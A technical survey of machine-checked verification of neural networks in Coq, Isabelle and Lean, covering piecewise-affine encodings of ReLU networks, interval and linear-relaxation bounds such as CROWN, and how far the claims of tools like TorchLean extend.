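Max pooling returns the largest value in a small window of a layer. Aleksandrov and Völlinger expect pooling to take extra effort, which comes mostly from its several inputs and more complicated polyhedra. For two inputs a and b, one piece returns b where a − b ≤ 0, and the other returns a where b − a ≤ 0. In the record's notation, the first piece has c = (1, −1) and the matrix [0 1], which selects b, and the second has c = (−1, 1) and the matrix [1 0], which selects a. The pieces meet along a whole line, so the univalence proof cannot reduce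 the overlap to one point. The proof still works because a ≤ b and b ≤ a on the overlap, so a = b and the two outputs are equal.

ReLU again provides a shorter route, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). If a ≥ b, the right side is b + (a − b) = a, and if a ≤ b, it is b + 0 = b. Coq's library has a lemma that max(p + n, p + m) = p + max(n, m), which gives this identity for real numbers when p = b, n = a − b and m = 0.

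Pooling windows often hold four values. A direct definition of the maximum of four inputs has four pieces, one for each input that could be the largest. Each piece has three constraints, which place the other inputs at or below the largest. One argument proves univalence for all six pairs of pieces. Where two pieces overlap, each of the two corresponding inputs is at most the other, so they are equal. Applying the two-input identity three times, as max(max(a, b), max(c, d)), needs no new polyhedra or univalence proof. But its three ReLUs have eight phase patterns, all of which occur, so a proof that goes through the patterns has eight cases instead of the direct definition's four. For instance, when a is the largest input, the comparison of c with d doesn't affect the output but still divides the inputs into two regions.

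## From one neuron to a whole network

A claim such as y ≤ 2.5 is about a network's output, which depends on every neuron, so a proof assistant needs a definition of the whole network as well as of ReLU. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's Coq development can turn a network into a single piecewise-affine function from input to output, whose definition lists every case. Brucker and Stell's Isabelle library keeps the layers separate and passes values through them, so the proof of each property has to handle the cases.

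The Coq model of a network is a list of layers of four kinds. A piecewise-affine layer holds one of the records from the previous section. A plain layer holds any Coq function on vectors, an unknown layer is a placeholder whose evaluation fails, and the output layer returns its input unchanged. Each layer's type includes its dimensions, so Coq rejects a network in which a layer with three outputs feeds a layer with two inputs. The affine map and the activation function are separate layers, as in PyTorch, and the affine map needs only one piece.

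### Concatenation: joining neurons into a layer

The ReLU record takes one number, but a layer of n neurons needs a function from n numbers to n numbers. Writing out the polyhedra of that function by hand would be slow and error-prone. Aleksandrov and Völlinger instead build it from one-dimensional functions with an operation called concatenation:

(f ⊕ g)(u, v) = (f(u), g(v)).

Here (u, v) is the vector that lists the entries of u and then those of v. To construct the record for f ⊕ g, Coq pairs every piece (P, M, b) of f with every piece (Q, N, d) of g. Each pair produces one new piece:

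- a constraint c·u ≤ e from P becomes (c, 0)·(u, v) ≤ e;
- a constraint c·v ≤ e from Q becomes (0, c)·(u, v) ≤ e;
- the matrix is [M 0; 0 N], where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks, and the vector is (b, d).

Because of the zeros, the new formula gives (Mu + b, Nv + d), so the two halves stay independent. For example, take two ReLUs with inputs z₁ and z₂. The piece where the first is inactive and the second is active has the constraints (1, 0)·z ≤ 0 and (0, −1)·z ≤ 0, the matrix [0 0; 0 1] and the vector (0, 0).

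The result must be a record of the same type, so it must include a proof of univalence. If (u, v) lies in two of the new polyhedra, then u lies in the two corresponding polyhedra of f. Since f is univalent, the first halves of the outputs are equal. The second halves are equal by the same argument with v and g.

By the correctness theorem for concatenation, if u is in the domain of f with f(u) = p, and v is in the domain of g with g(v) = q, then (u, v) is in the domain of f ⊕ g and (f ⊕ g)(u, v) = (p, q). The idea is simple, but the Coq proof uses many lemmas about block matrices and reshaping vectors. Repeatedly concatenating the one-dimensional record gives a ReLU layer of any width.

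### Composition: pulling constraints back to the input

Suppose g maps x to z and f maps z to y. To evaluate f(g(x)) by hand, one finds a piece (Q, N, d) of g that contains x, computes z = Nx + d, and then finds a piece (P, M, b) of f that contains z. A single record for the composed function has to make both tests on x. The constraints of P are about z, so Aleksandrov and Völlinger substitute the formula for z:

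c·z ≤ e becomes c·(Nx + d) ≤ e, which is (cᵀN)·x ≤ e − c·d.

The vector cᵀ is c written as a row. The new polyhedron has all the constraints of Q and the rewritten constraints of P. The affine formula on it is M(Nx + d) + b = (MN)x + (Md + b).

The paper's example network, which has weight matrix [2.7 0; 1 0.01] and biases 1 and 0.25 followed by two ReLUs, shows how a bias enters the rewritten constraint. The first ReLU is active when −z₁ ≤ 0, so c = (−1, 0) and e = 0. The rewritten constraint is −2.7x₁ ≤ 1, which puts the boundary at x₁ ≈ −0.37. If the formula used e + c·d instead of e − c·d, the boundary would move to x₁ ≈ 0.37. The inactive piece gives 0 there and the active piece gives 2, so the univalence proof would be impossible.

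With the correct formula, the composed function is univalent. If x lies in two composed polyhedra, both give the same z because g is univalent, and then the same y because f is univalent. The correctness theorem has the same form as the one for concatenation. If g is defined at x with value z, and f is defined at z with value y, then the composed function is defined at x with value y.

A supporting lemma shows that composition only makes g's polyhedra smaller. A boundary that an early layer introduces therefore stays in the final list, even if later layers cancel its effect on the output.

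### The small network as four pieces

The example network from the first section has the weight matrix [1 1; 1 −1], no biases, two ReLUs and the output map [1 1]. Composing the output map with the ReLU layer gives four pieces, with the matrices [1 1], [1 0], [0 1] and [0 0]. Composing these with the first affine map gives the whole network as a function of x₁ and x₂:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Region | Output y |
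|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |

The two diagonals of the plane separate the four regions. All four contain the origin, where every formula gives 0, and neighbouring regions share a half-line on which their formulas agree. For example, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are equal on the half-line x₁ = x₂ ≥ 0. The general proofs about concatenation and composition already establish these agreements, so they don't need to be checked for this particular network.

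The claim that y ≤ 2.5 on the square [−1, 1]² splits into four goals, one for each row, and lra, Coq's procedure for linear arithmetic, can prove each of them. Aleksandrov and Völlinger regard access to lra and to external solvers as the main benefit of having a single function, but the 2023 paper leaves the encodings that would produce such goals automatically to future work.

### Which inputs the final theorem covers

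A recursive Coq function transforms the whole network. It returns the identity for the output layer. For a piecewise-affine layer, it transforms the remaining layers and then composes the result with the current one. If any layer is plain or unknown, the function returns None for the whole network.

This happens even if a plain layer contains max(0, x), because the transformation does not analyze the bodies of ordinary Coq functions. The transformation also fails for a network with ReLU hidden layers and a sigmoid output, because the sigmoid's S-shaped curve has no affine pieces. The user could still transform the layers before the sigmoid as a separate network.

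When the transformation of a network 𝒩 succeeds, it produces a piecewise-affine function f. The final theorem is:

for every x in the domain of f, f(x) = 𝒩(x).

The theorem holds trivially if f's domain is empty, but a partial gap is easier to overlook. If an activation function had no piece for pre-activations strictly between 0 and 1, f would be undefined for every input that produces such a pre-activation. A proof that y ≤ 2.5 on every piece of f would then not cover those inputs. Ruling this out requires also proving that f's domain equals the network's.

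For ReLU networks, the theorems above make that proof a short induction. The one-dimensional record has a value everywhere. By the concatenation theorem, the combined input is in the domain, so a ReLU layer also has a value everywhere. Every affine map does too, and the composition theorem extends this to the whole network layer by layer. A layer with a different activation function, or with max pooling, needs its own proof of coverage before the same induction applies.

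### Counting the pieces

Concatenation and composition both pair every piece of one function with every piece of the other, so combining functions with p and q pieces gives one with pq pieces. An affine map has one piece and a ReLU has two, so a network with n ReLUs becomes a list of 2ⁿ pieces, regardless of how the ReLUs are arranged into layers. For an ACAS Xu network, the list would have 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, one for each phase pattern from the first section, and each entry would have 300 constraints.

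Many of these entries can be empty, because the construction does not check whether any input satisfies the combined constraints. The third neuron from the first section, with pre-activation x₁ + 3, adds no phase patterns on the square [−1, 1]², but it doubles the Coq list to eight entries. One of these entries is empty even on the whole plane, because the first two ReLUs are both active only when x₁ ≥ 0 and the third is inactive only when x₁ ≤ −3.

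If the third pre-activation were x₁ instead, no entry would be empty, but two would contain only the origin. One of these requires the first two ReLUs to be active, which means x₁ ≥ |x₂|, and the third to be inactive, which means x₁ ≤ 0. Empty and single-point entries don't break univalence or change the function's values, but they add work to any proof that goes through the list.

Geometry limits how many entries can matter. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a hyperplane (a line when there are two inputs). In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 ReLUs in its first hidden layer, so that layer creates at most 2,369,936 regions, while its Coq list has 2⁵⁰ entries, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

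Discarding empty entries as they arise would therefore shorten the list by a factor of almost 500 million at the first layer alone. But discarding each one would require proving that its constraints contradict one another, and five more hidden layers would divide the remaining regions further.

These figures are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer regions, depending on its weights. Aleksandrov and Völlinger suggest estimating the size of the list from the network's architecture, which gives a range for networks of that shape. They cite Montúfar and colleagues (2014) on the number of linear regions in deep networks.

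### Three models of a network in Isabelle

Keeping the layers in the model avoids the list. A model of a network with 300 ReLUs then contains 300 calls to the activation function, and evaluating it at one input takes 300 comparisons with 0. Brucker and Stell provide three such models.

The graph model represents a network as textbooks do, with neurons joined by weighted edges. The neurons are numbered, and every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one, which rules out loops. To predict an output, Isabelle starts at the output edge and works backwards, computing the values of the neurons that feed it. The definition collects these values in a set, where two equal values would count only once and make the sum wrong. Brucker and Stell prevent this by storing each value with the number of the neuron it came from.

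The list model represents a network as a sequence of layers, in the style of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, and stores weights as lists of numbers. A dense layer, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, computes weighted sums, adds the biases and applies the activation function to the whole list of pre-activations. The model can therefore also include functions such as argmax, whose outputs depend on several neurons. The matrix model has the same layers but uses Isabelle's vectors and matrices. Brucker and Stell recommend lists for proofs about a particular network and matrices for proofs about networks in general.

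An equivalence theorem lets users move between the list and matrix models. If the layer dimensions fit together and every activation function preserves the length of its input, a network in the list model gives the same prediction as its conversion to the matrix model. The proof is by induction over the layers. Further lemmas show that converting a network to the other model and back returns the original network. For graphs, the library has functions that add dense, activation and output layers, and lemmas showing that these functions connect the neurons in the right pattern. These lemmas don't cover the numbers that the network computes.

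For the list model, Brucker and Stell prove that a well-formed network returns a prediction exactly when the input has as many entries as the input layer. Only an input of the wrong length can produce None, so the model has no counterpart to the gaps in a Coq record.

### A complete formula for a line classifier

The library's most detailed case study is a network that detects lines in 2 × 2 pixel images. Each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The network has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs, which stand for a horizontal line, a vertical line and no line. The hidden neurons use the discontinuous binary step function, so the network does not fit in a Coq record.

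Brucker and Stell prove a formula for the output at every input. It consists of sums and differences of eight step functions, all of which depend on the same weighted sum of the pixels,

s = x₃ + 2x₂ + 4x₁ + 8x₀.

Worked out case by case, their formula gives:

- [0, 1, 0] if 2.5 < s ≤ 3.5 or 11.5 < s ≤ 12.5;
- [0, 0, 1] if 4.5 < s ≤ 5.5 or 9.5 < s ≤ 10.5;
- [1, 0, 0], meaning no line, for every other s.

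For a purely black and white image, s is the number whose binary digits are the four pixels. The four images with a line give 3, 12, 5 and 10. Sixteen step neurons have 65,536 possible patterns of zeros and ones, but this trained network distinguishes only nine ranges of s. The network is an extreme example because every threshold in the formula depends on the same sum.

Several theorems follow from the formula. For any four real numbers, exactly one output is 1 and the others are 0, so the network never reports two classes. It also gives the right answer near each of the four line images. For example, if x₃ and x₂ are at least 0.96 and the other two pixels are at most 0.04, then s lies between 2.88 and 3.48, and the output is [0, 1, 0]. This range of s fixes the values of all eight step functions, so the proof needs no case split. The theorem would be false with a tolerance of 0.05 instead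 of 0.04, since s could then reach 3.6.

For one of the other lines, Brucker and Stell prove a tolerance of 0.05, and the theorem depends on the step function's value at 0. The pixels x₃ and x₁ range from 0.95 to 1, and x₂ and x₀ range from 0 to 0.05. At the corner where x₃ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₀ = 0.05, s is exactly 5.5, and one of the step functions receives the input 0. Because it returns 0 there, the network reports a line. If it returned 1 instead, the network would report no line and the theorem would be false. Another of the four robustness theorems reaches a threshold in the same way, at s = 10.5.

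All four theorems cover only small neighbourhoods of clean images. A light grey image with every pixel at 0.2 gives s = 3, so the network wrongly classifies it as containing a line. The complete formula makes such failures easy to find, but a robustness theorem alone would not reveal them.

### How Isabelle carries out these proofs

The proof method predict_layer unfolds a network's definition layer by layer, using simplification rules that Isabelle collects when it imports the network. For the line classifier in the list model, ordinary simplification proves each robustness theorem in one step once the formula is available. Brucker and Stell need two further proof methods to prove the same theorems directly in the matrix model, which supports their recommendation of lists for particular networks.

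Isabelle can also prove a statement about a fixed input by evaluating it. The method eval translates the definitions into a program, runs it and accepts the result as a proof. Brucker and Stell say this is often much faster than the alternatives, but it requires trusting Isabelle's code generator. Normalization by evaluation is a slower alternative. The import command also has a setting that accepts the required properties of a network without proving them, so it is worth checking which setting a development uses.

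The second case study relies on evaluation. Its network, called compass, has nine inputs for an image of 3 × 3 pixels, three hidden neurons and four outputs for the directions north-west, north-east, south-east and south-west. Brucker and Stell prove that it classifies four reference images correctly, and that its outputs on four test inputs are within 0.001 of TensorFlow's. These theorems cover only individual inputs, so they are close to ordinary tests, except that Isabelle computes with exact real numbers. All the neurons use the identity as their activation function, so the network is a single affine map rather than a piecewise one.

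Neither case study contains a ReLU. The library defines ReLU, and its theorems about the three models apply to networks that use it, but the examples do not test how well the proof methods work when many ReLUs can be in either phase. The step neurons are the closest test, but the single weighted sum keeps the number of cases small. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) describes an earlier prototype that imports networks from TensorFlow, and demonstrates it on a network trained to classify digits.

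### Intervals instead of a complete formula

A complete formula becomes unwieldy when the cases do not collapse as they do for the line classifier. Stell's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (2025), offers two alternatives alongside closed-form proofs. Interval analysis replaces each number with a range that contains it. Interval refinement divides the input set into smaller boxes and analyses each separately.

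In the small network, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2 on the square [−1, 1]², so both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2. Interval analysis treats the two ReLUs as if both could reach 2 at the same input, so it gives only y ≤ 4. Dividing the square into 16 smaller squares with sides of 0.5 reduces the worst bound to 2.5, which proves the claim. This bound occurs, for instance, on the square where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.5, because z₁ is at most 1.5 there and z₂ at most 1.

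This proof has 16 cases, while the list of pieces had four, but the number of boxes depends on the inputs and the precision required, not directly on the number of ReLUs. Dividing each input's range into four parts gives 1,024 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 4⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 × 28 pixel image. Refinement is therefore more promising for controllers with few inputs than for image classifiers.

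Stell shows that refinement can reach any desired precision and proves that network computations are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For ReLU, this multiple is 1. The binary step function is not Lipschitz continuous, because any interval that contains 0 and some positive numbers, however narrow, gives both 0 and 1. Refinement can therefore remain inconclusive at the thresholds of the line classifier, where the complete formula gives an exact answer.

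### The size of the networks in these proofs

The concrete networks in the Coq paper and the Isabelle library are tiny:

| Network | Proof assistant | Inputs and layer widths | Activation | Weights and biases | Theorems about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example of Aleksandrov and Völlinger | Coq | 2 inputs, 2 ReLUs | ReLU | 6 | none; it shows how to write a network |
| Compass, by Brucker and Stell | Isabelle | 9, 3, 4 | identity | 46 | correct class for four images |
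| Line classifier, by Brucker and Stell | Isabelle | 4, 16, 3 | binary step | 131 | formula for every input; robustness near four images |

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 weights and biases, roughly a hundred times as many as the line classifier, but it is a small benchmark for automatic verifiers.

An earlier Coq model by Bagnall and Stewart (2019) allows only ReLU activations and computes with a custom kind of floating-point number. Aleksandrov and Völlinger say its purpose was to prove generalization guarantees, which concern a network's error on data it was not trained on. Such a guarantee can hold even if the network gets some answers wrong, whereas the bound y ≤ 2.5 is false if even one input violates it.

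George and colleagues, working in Lean, focus on the separation between the software that runs a network and the software that analyses it. The Isabelle case studies have the same separation. Brucker and Stell train their networks in TensorFlow, import them into Isabelle and compare the two versions' predictions on test inputs. The predictions agree within 0.001 on four images, which is useful evidence that the import worked but does not show how the two versions compare on other inputs.

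## Proving linear bounds on ReLU

Most automatic verifiers replace each ReLU with linear bounds that hold in both phases, then combine these into a bound on the output. This avoids an exponential search through the phase patterns, but the method is incomplete on its own. A machine-checked proof of such a method has to show that the bounds on a single ReLU are correct, and that combining correct bounds gives another correct bound.

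### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation applies the interval analysis from Stell's thesis layer by layer, starting from the inputs. For a weighted sum, the rule depends on the signs of the weights. TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of the framework's guide, gives the example 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 2. The lower bound uses the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, which gives 0 − 4 + 0.5 = −3.5. The upper bound uses the largest x₁ and the smallest x₂, which gives 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5.

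For a whole layer, George and colleagues write the weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻, where neither part has negative entries. If the inputs lie between the vectors l and u, the pre-activations lie between

W⁺l − W⁻u + b and W⁺u − W⁻l + b.

Because ReLU is monotone, it then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For a single weighted sum or a single ReLU, these intervals are as narrow as possible. Combining them can give loose bounds, because an interval does not show which inputs produce its extreme values. Suppose a classifier gives one class the score x and another x − 0.1, with x between 0 and 1. The first score is always 0.1 higher. But the separate intervals are [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], which allow the first score to be as much as 0.9 lower. The small network's interval bound, y ≤ 4, is loose for the same reason.

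### Two lines around a ReLU

A linear relaxation keeps some of the lost information by bounding ReLU between two affine functions of its pre-activation x. Suppose l ≤ x ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active on the whole interval and both functions can be x. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and both can be 0. These bounds are exact. In the remaining case, l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable and the bounds are

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

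The lower bound αx ≤ ReLU(x) follows from two cases. If x ≥ 0, then αx ≤ x = ReLU(x) because α ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then αx ≤ 0 = ReLU(x) because α ≥ 0. The proof does not use l or u, so the bound holds for every real x.

For the upper bound, first take l ≤ x ≤ 0. Then x − l ≥ 0, and both u and u − l are positive, so the right-hand side is at least 0, which is ReLU(x). Now take 0 ≤ x ≤ u, where ReLU(x) = x. Subtracting x from the right-hand side gives

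u(x − l)/(u − l) − x = −l(u − x)/(u − l),

which is at least 0 because −l and u − l are positive and u − x ≥ 0. Both arguments cover x = 0, so the proof works whichever branch the definition of ReLU uses there.

Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound depends on the interval being correct. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. At x = 2 it gives 1.5, which is less than ReLU(2) = 2. A wrong interval in an early layer can therefore invalidate every bound that follows.

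If we know only that x lies in [l, u], no affine upper bound is tighter than this one. The line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), which both lie on the graph of ReLU, so any other valid line must be at least as high at both points and therefore everywhere between them. Gokavarapu proves on paper that the upper line, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, encloses the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU on [l, u], which is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

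The same triangle appears when a solver takes the exact encoding, which uses a 0-or-1 variable δ, and lets δ take any value from 0 to 1. The condition y ≤ uδ then gives δ ≥ y/u. Since l is negative, substituting this into y ≤ x − l + lδ gives y ≤ x − l + ly/u, which rearranges to the upper line.

The relaxation is loosest at the boundary point x = 0, where the upper line exceeds ReLU by −ul/(u − l). This gap is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] but less than 0.1 for [−0.1, 2]. Narrower intervals in one layer therefore give tighter lines there and usually narrower intervals in the next layer.

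The choice of α matters when a later layer subtracts the ReLU's output, because an upper bound on the difference then uses the lower line αx. For example, the largest value of 0.5x − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 is 0, at x = 0. The lower line gives the upper bound (0.5 − α)x, which can reach 0.5 if α is 0 or 1 but is always 0 if α is 0.5. CROWN, a widely used family of relaxation methods, originally chose between such lines by a fixed rule, while its α-CROWN variant searches for values of α that tighten the final bound. A proof of correctness need not cover this search, since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound.

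### Endpoints at 0 and intervals with one point

The formula for the upper line divides by u − l, which is 0 when the interval contains a single point. This can happen when the property fixes the inputs that a neuron depends on. The code that George and colleagues print first tests 0 ≤ l, then u ≤ 0, and divides only if both tests fail, in which case l < 0 < u and u − l is positive. The table shows how the code handles the edge cases.

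| Interval | Test that succeeds | Upper and lower line | Result of the division formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0 < u | 0 ≤ l | x | x |
| l < 0 = u | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l = u = 0 | 0 ≤ l | x, which equals 0 here | division by zero |
| l = u > 0 | 0 ≤ l | x | division by zero |
| l = u < 0 | u ≤ 0 | 0 | division by zero |

If only one endpoint is 0, the formula still gives the exact line. But the tests have to include equality. If they were 0 < l and u < 0, the interval [0, 0] would fail both and cause a division by zero.

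A proof assistant may not report division by zero as an error. Lean's mathematical library defines a/0 as 0 for real numbers, so Lean would accept a definition without the tests. For l = u = 3, that definition would give the upper bound 0, although ReLU(3) = 3. Running it only on ordinary intervals might not reveal the problem, but trying to prove the bound correct would, since the statement is false for that interval.

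*Certified but Private* (2026) avoids the division when checking a relaxation. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods to prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, here the network's weights. To check a proposed upper line h, the protocol proves that h(l) = ReLU(l) and h(u) = ReLU(u). These equations are enough because ReLU is convex, so its graph between l and u never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. If l = u, the equations are the same, and any line through that point is a valid bound on the one-point interval.

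For the lower line, the protocol proves that the slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1. An optional lookup allows any slope from 0 to 1. None of these checks requires knowing the phase. The cryptography is slow, however. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN computed the bounds in 0.44 seconds, while producing the proof took 226 seconds and verifying it took almost 10.

### The small network, bounded three ways

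In the small network, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = (2x₁ + 4)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x₂ cancels because it raises one pre-activation by as much as it lowers the other. The bound of 3 is tighter than the interval bound of 4 but still too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. That property does hold, since the true maximum of y is 2, reached for example at (1, 0).

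At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1, and the upper line gives 1.5 for each ReLU instead of 1. The triangle contains the point with pre-activation 1 and output 1.5, so other lines derived from the same intervals cannot rule out y = 3 either. Proving the claim requires narrower intervals, a case split, or a constraint that links the two ReLUs.

On other networks the relaxation is exact. The verifier ny, which is still under development, includes a test network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals give an upper bound of 2, while the relaxation gives (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, the true maximum. The relaxation is exact here because its lines touch ReLU at the ends of the interval, where |x| is largest. In the small network, by contrast, every input with y = 2 puts at least one pre-activation strictly inside its interval.

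The derivation of y ≤ 3 is easy to check because it only adds inequalities: the upper lines for h₁ and h₂, and x₁ ≤ 1. Gokavarapu bases a certificate format on this observation. The certificate lists a non-negative multiplier for each available inequality, and a checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the weighted sum gives the claimed bound. In this example, the three multipliers are all 1 once the formulas for z₁ and z₂ are substituted. The solver that finds the multipliers can use rounded arithmetic because the checker repeats the addition exactly.

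For deeper networks, CROWN works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient in the current formula for the output is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. After the first layer, the upper bound is an affine function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

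This procedure needs an interval for every pre-activation before it starts. A faster variant takes these intervals from interval propagation, while full CROWN makes a separate backward pass for each one, which can take prohibitively long. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports tests on sequence models, whose computations grow with the length of the text. At a context distance of 128, a single CROWN bound took 8.4 minutes on one model and did not finish within 15 minutes on another. These models are not plain ReLU networks, but running time grows in the same way for every relaxation method that refines its intermediate intervals with separate backward passes.

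### TorchLean's theorems about bounds

TorchLean represents a network as a computation graph, a list of nodes in evaluation order. Each node has an operator tag (such as linear or relu), an output shape, and the indices of the earlier nodes that supply its inputs. George and colleagues define the meaning of each tag once in Lean. Evaluation and bound propagation use the same graph, so a theorem about bounds applies to the same relu that Lean evaluates.

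Users normally write a model as a program, which TorchLean compiles to a graph. For a restricted class of programs, George and colleagues prove that the graph gives the same result as the program for every input, including the same error when shapes do not match. They leave a proof for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

Their interval theorem assumes that the nodes are in order, that every operator belongs to a supported list, and that each input lies in its declared interval. Under these assumptions, every node's value lies in the interval computed for it, provided that evaluation returns a value and propagation returns an interval. The proof is by induction over the nodes. By the induction hypothesis, the pre-activation at a ReLU node lies between l and u. Since ReLU is monotone, its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

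The proviso plays a similar role to the domain hypothesis in the Coq theorem about whole networks. If propagation returns nothing for the output node, the theorem is still true but gives no bound on the output. TorchLean's guide lists addition, subtraction, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU and four smooth functions as supported, but not convolution or max pooling. The software can compute bounds for other operators, but according to the guide, those bounds should not be treated as proved.

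For linear relaxations, TorchLean attaches two affine functions of the network's inputs to each node. An external verifier can supply these functions in a certificate, together with an interval for each pre-activation, the values of α, and optional phase data. The phase data assigns each ReLU a number β, which is −1 for inactive, 1 for active and 0 for no claim. George and colleagues state a soundness result for the corresponding lines, assuming that 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and that the phases agree with the intervals.

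A phase β agrees with the interval [l, u] if u ≤ 0 when β = −1, or l ≥ 0 when β = 1. On the interval [−1, 2], Lean rejects both fixed phases and permits only β = 0, for which the upper line has slope 2/3. The function that builds a layer's relaxations, described in the TorchLean documentation, returns a result only when every phase agrees with its interval, so a single mismatch is enough to reject the layer.

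Including equality in these comparisons is useful because verifiers often fix a phase by cutting the input set where a pre-activation is 0. In the guide's example, ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, cutting at x = 0.5 produces the pre-activation intervals [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], both of which have 0 as an endpoint. A checker that required strict inequalities would reject both phases without being any safer, because the two formulas for ReLU agree at 0.

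To check a certificate, Lean goes through the nodes in order, recomputes each node's affine bounds from those of its parents, and compares them with the supplied bounds. It does not need to repeat the search for α. The comparison allows a small tolerance because the file stores decimals. An accepted bound can therefore be slightly tighter than the recomputed one, which matters if a property holds by less than the accumulated tolerance.

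Some imported files get a weaker check. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* describes files from verifiers that divide the input region into boxes. Lean checks that each box lies inside the region and that the lower bound reported for each verified box exceeds its threshold. Lean does not recompute these lower bounds, so they remain assumptions.

### What "Lean-verified" covers

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 robustness problems for networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the file formats of the verification contest:

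| Bounds computed by | Method | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported values of α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| external program on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| external program on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Interval bounds were too loose to prove any problem safe, but unproved problems count as unknown, and the networks may all be safe. Importing the values of α saved time but did not prove any more problems safe. George and colleagues take this as a sign that further progress needs better intermediate bounds or case splits. The 13 results rest on the external program alone until Lean has replayed the files it exported.

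George and colleagues call the Lean results "Lean-verified", but the runs used Float, Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point type. Lean passes Float operations to compiled code outside its logic, so the kernel has no definition of them and cannot confirm that a computed margin was positive or that rounding did not push a bound past the true value.

For the six problems, "Lean-verified" therefore means that a program written in Lean recomputed the bounds and found them sufficient. Under the paper's definitions, this counts as "checked", since "proved" is reserved for Lean theorems. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current project overview, makes the same distinction. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem, with its assumptions met, and a Lean proof requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the bounds. The Python script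 that converts the benchmark files must also be trusted.

Errors in 64-bit arithmetic are usually tiny, so the six answers are probably right unless a margin was very small. This is good numerical evidence, but it is not yet a proof about these networks.

LeanCert, another Lean library, shows how to close part of this gap. It proves numerical bounds with rational numbers, among other formats, and includes interval propagation and linear relaxations for ReLU networks. Its checkers have soundness theorems, so the remaining step is to prove that a checker returned "true". By default, LeanCert runs the checker as compiled code, which adds the compiler and runtime system to the trusted base. Users can instead have the kernel evaluate the checker, which removes both from the trusted base but may take much longer.

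The TorchLean paper's other robustness result is for a linear classifier of 8 × 8 digit images, which labels 349 of 360 test images correctly. Lean's checker certifies 318 of the 360 as robust when each input value can change by 0.02, taking 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. Because the classifier contains no ReLU, the result tests the graph and the comparison of class scores but not the relaxation.

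The figure of 318 may also be too low. The checker compares a lower bound on one class's score with upper bounds on the others, as in the example with scores x and x − 0.1. For a linear classifier, subtracting one score's formula from the other before applying intervals would give the exact smallest margin.

### Other machine-checked bounding rules

The TorchLean proofs cover a fixed set of rules, and each new rule needs another proof. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) automated more of this work in *ConstraintFlow*. They designed a small language for writing bounding methods in tens of lines, instead of the thousands in existing libraries, and a procedure for checking the rules of those methods. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) then gave the language a formal semantics and introduced a new checking procedure, ProveSound.

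ProveSound represents the possible surroundings of a neuron by a symbolic network, whose weights and values are unknowns. It then asks an SMT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetic conditions, whether a rule can ever give a wrong bound. For ReLU's upper line, the core of the question is whether any numbers satisfy

l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and max(0, x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

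The proof above shows that none do, and a solver that establishes this has verified the rule without a handwritten proof. This requires trusting more code, since an SMT solver is much bigger than a proof assistant's kernel. The verification is also bounded. Singh and colleagues describe it as covering arbitrary architectures within a size limit. It applies to the rules as written in the language, so an optimized implementation of the same method could still contain a bug.

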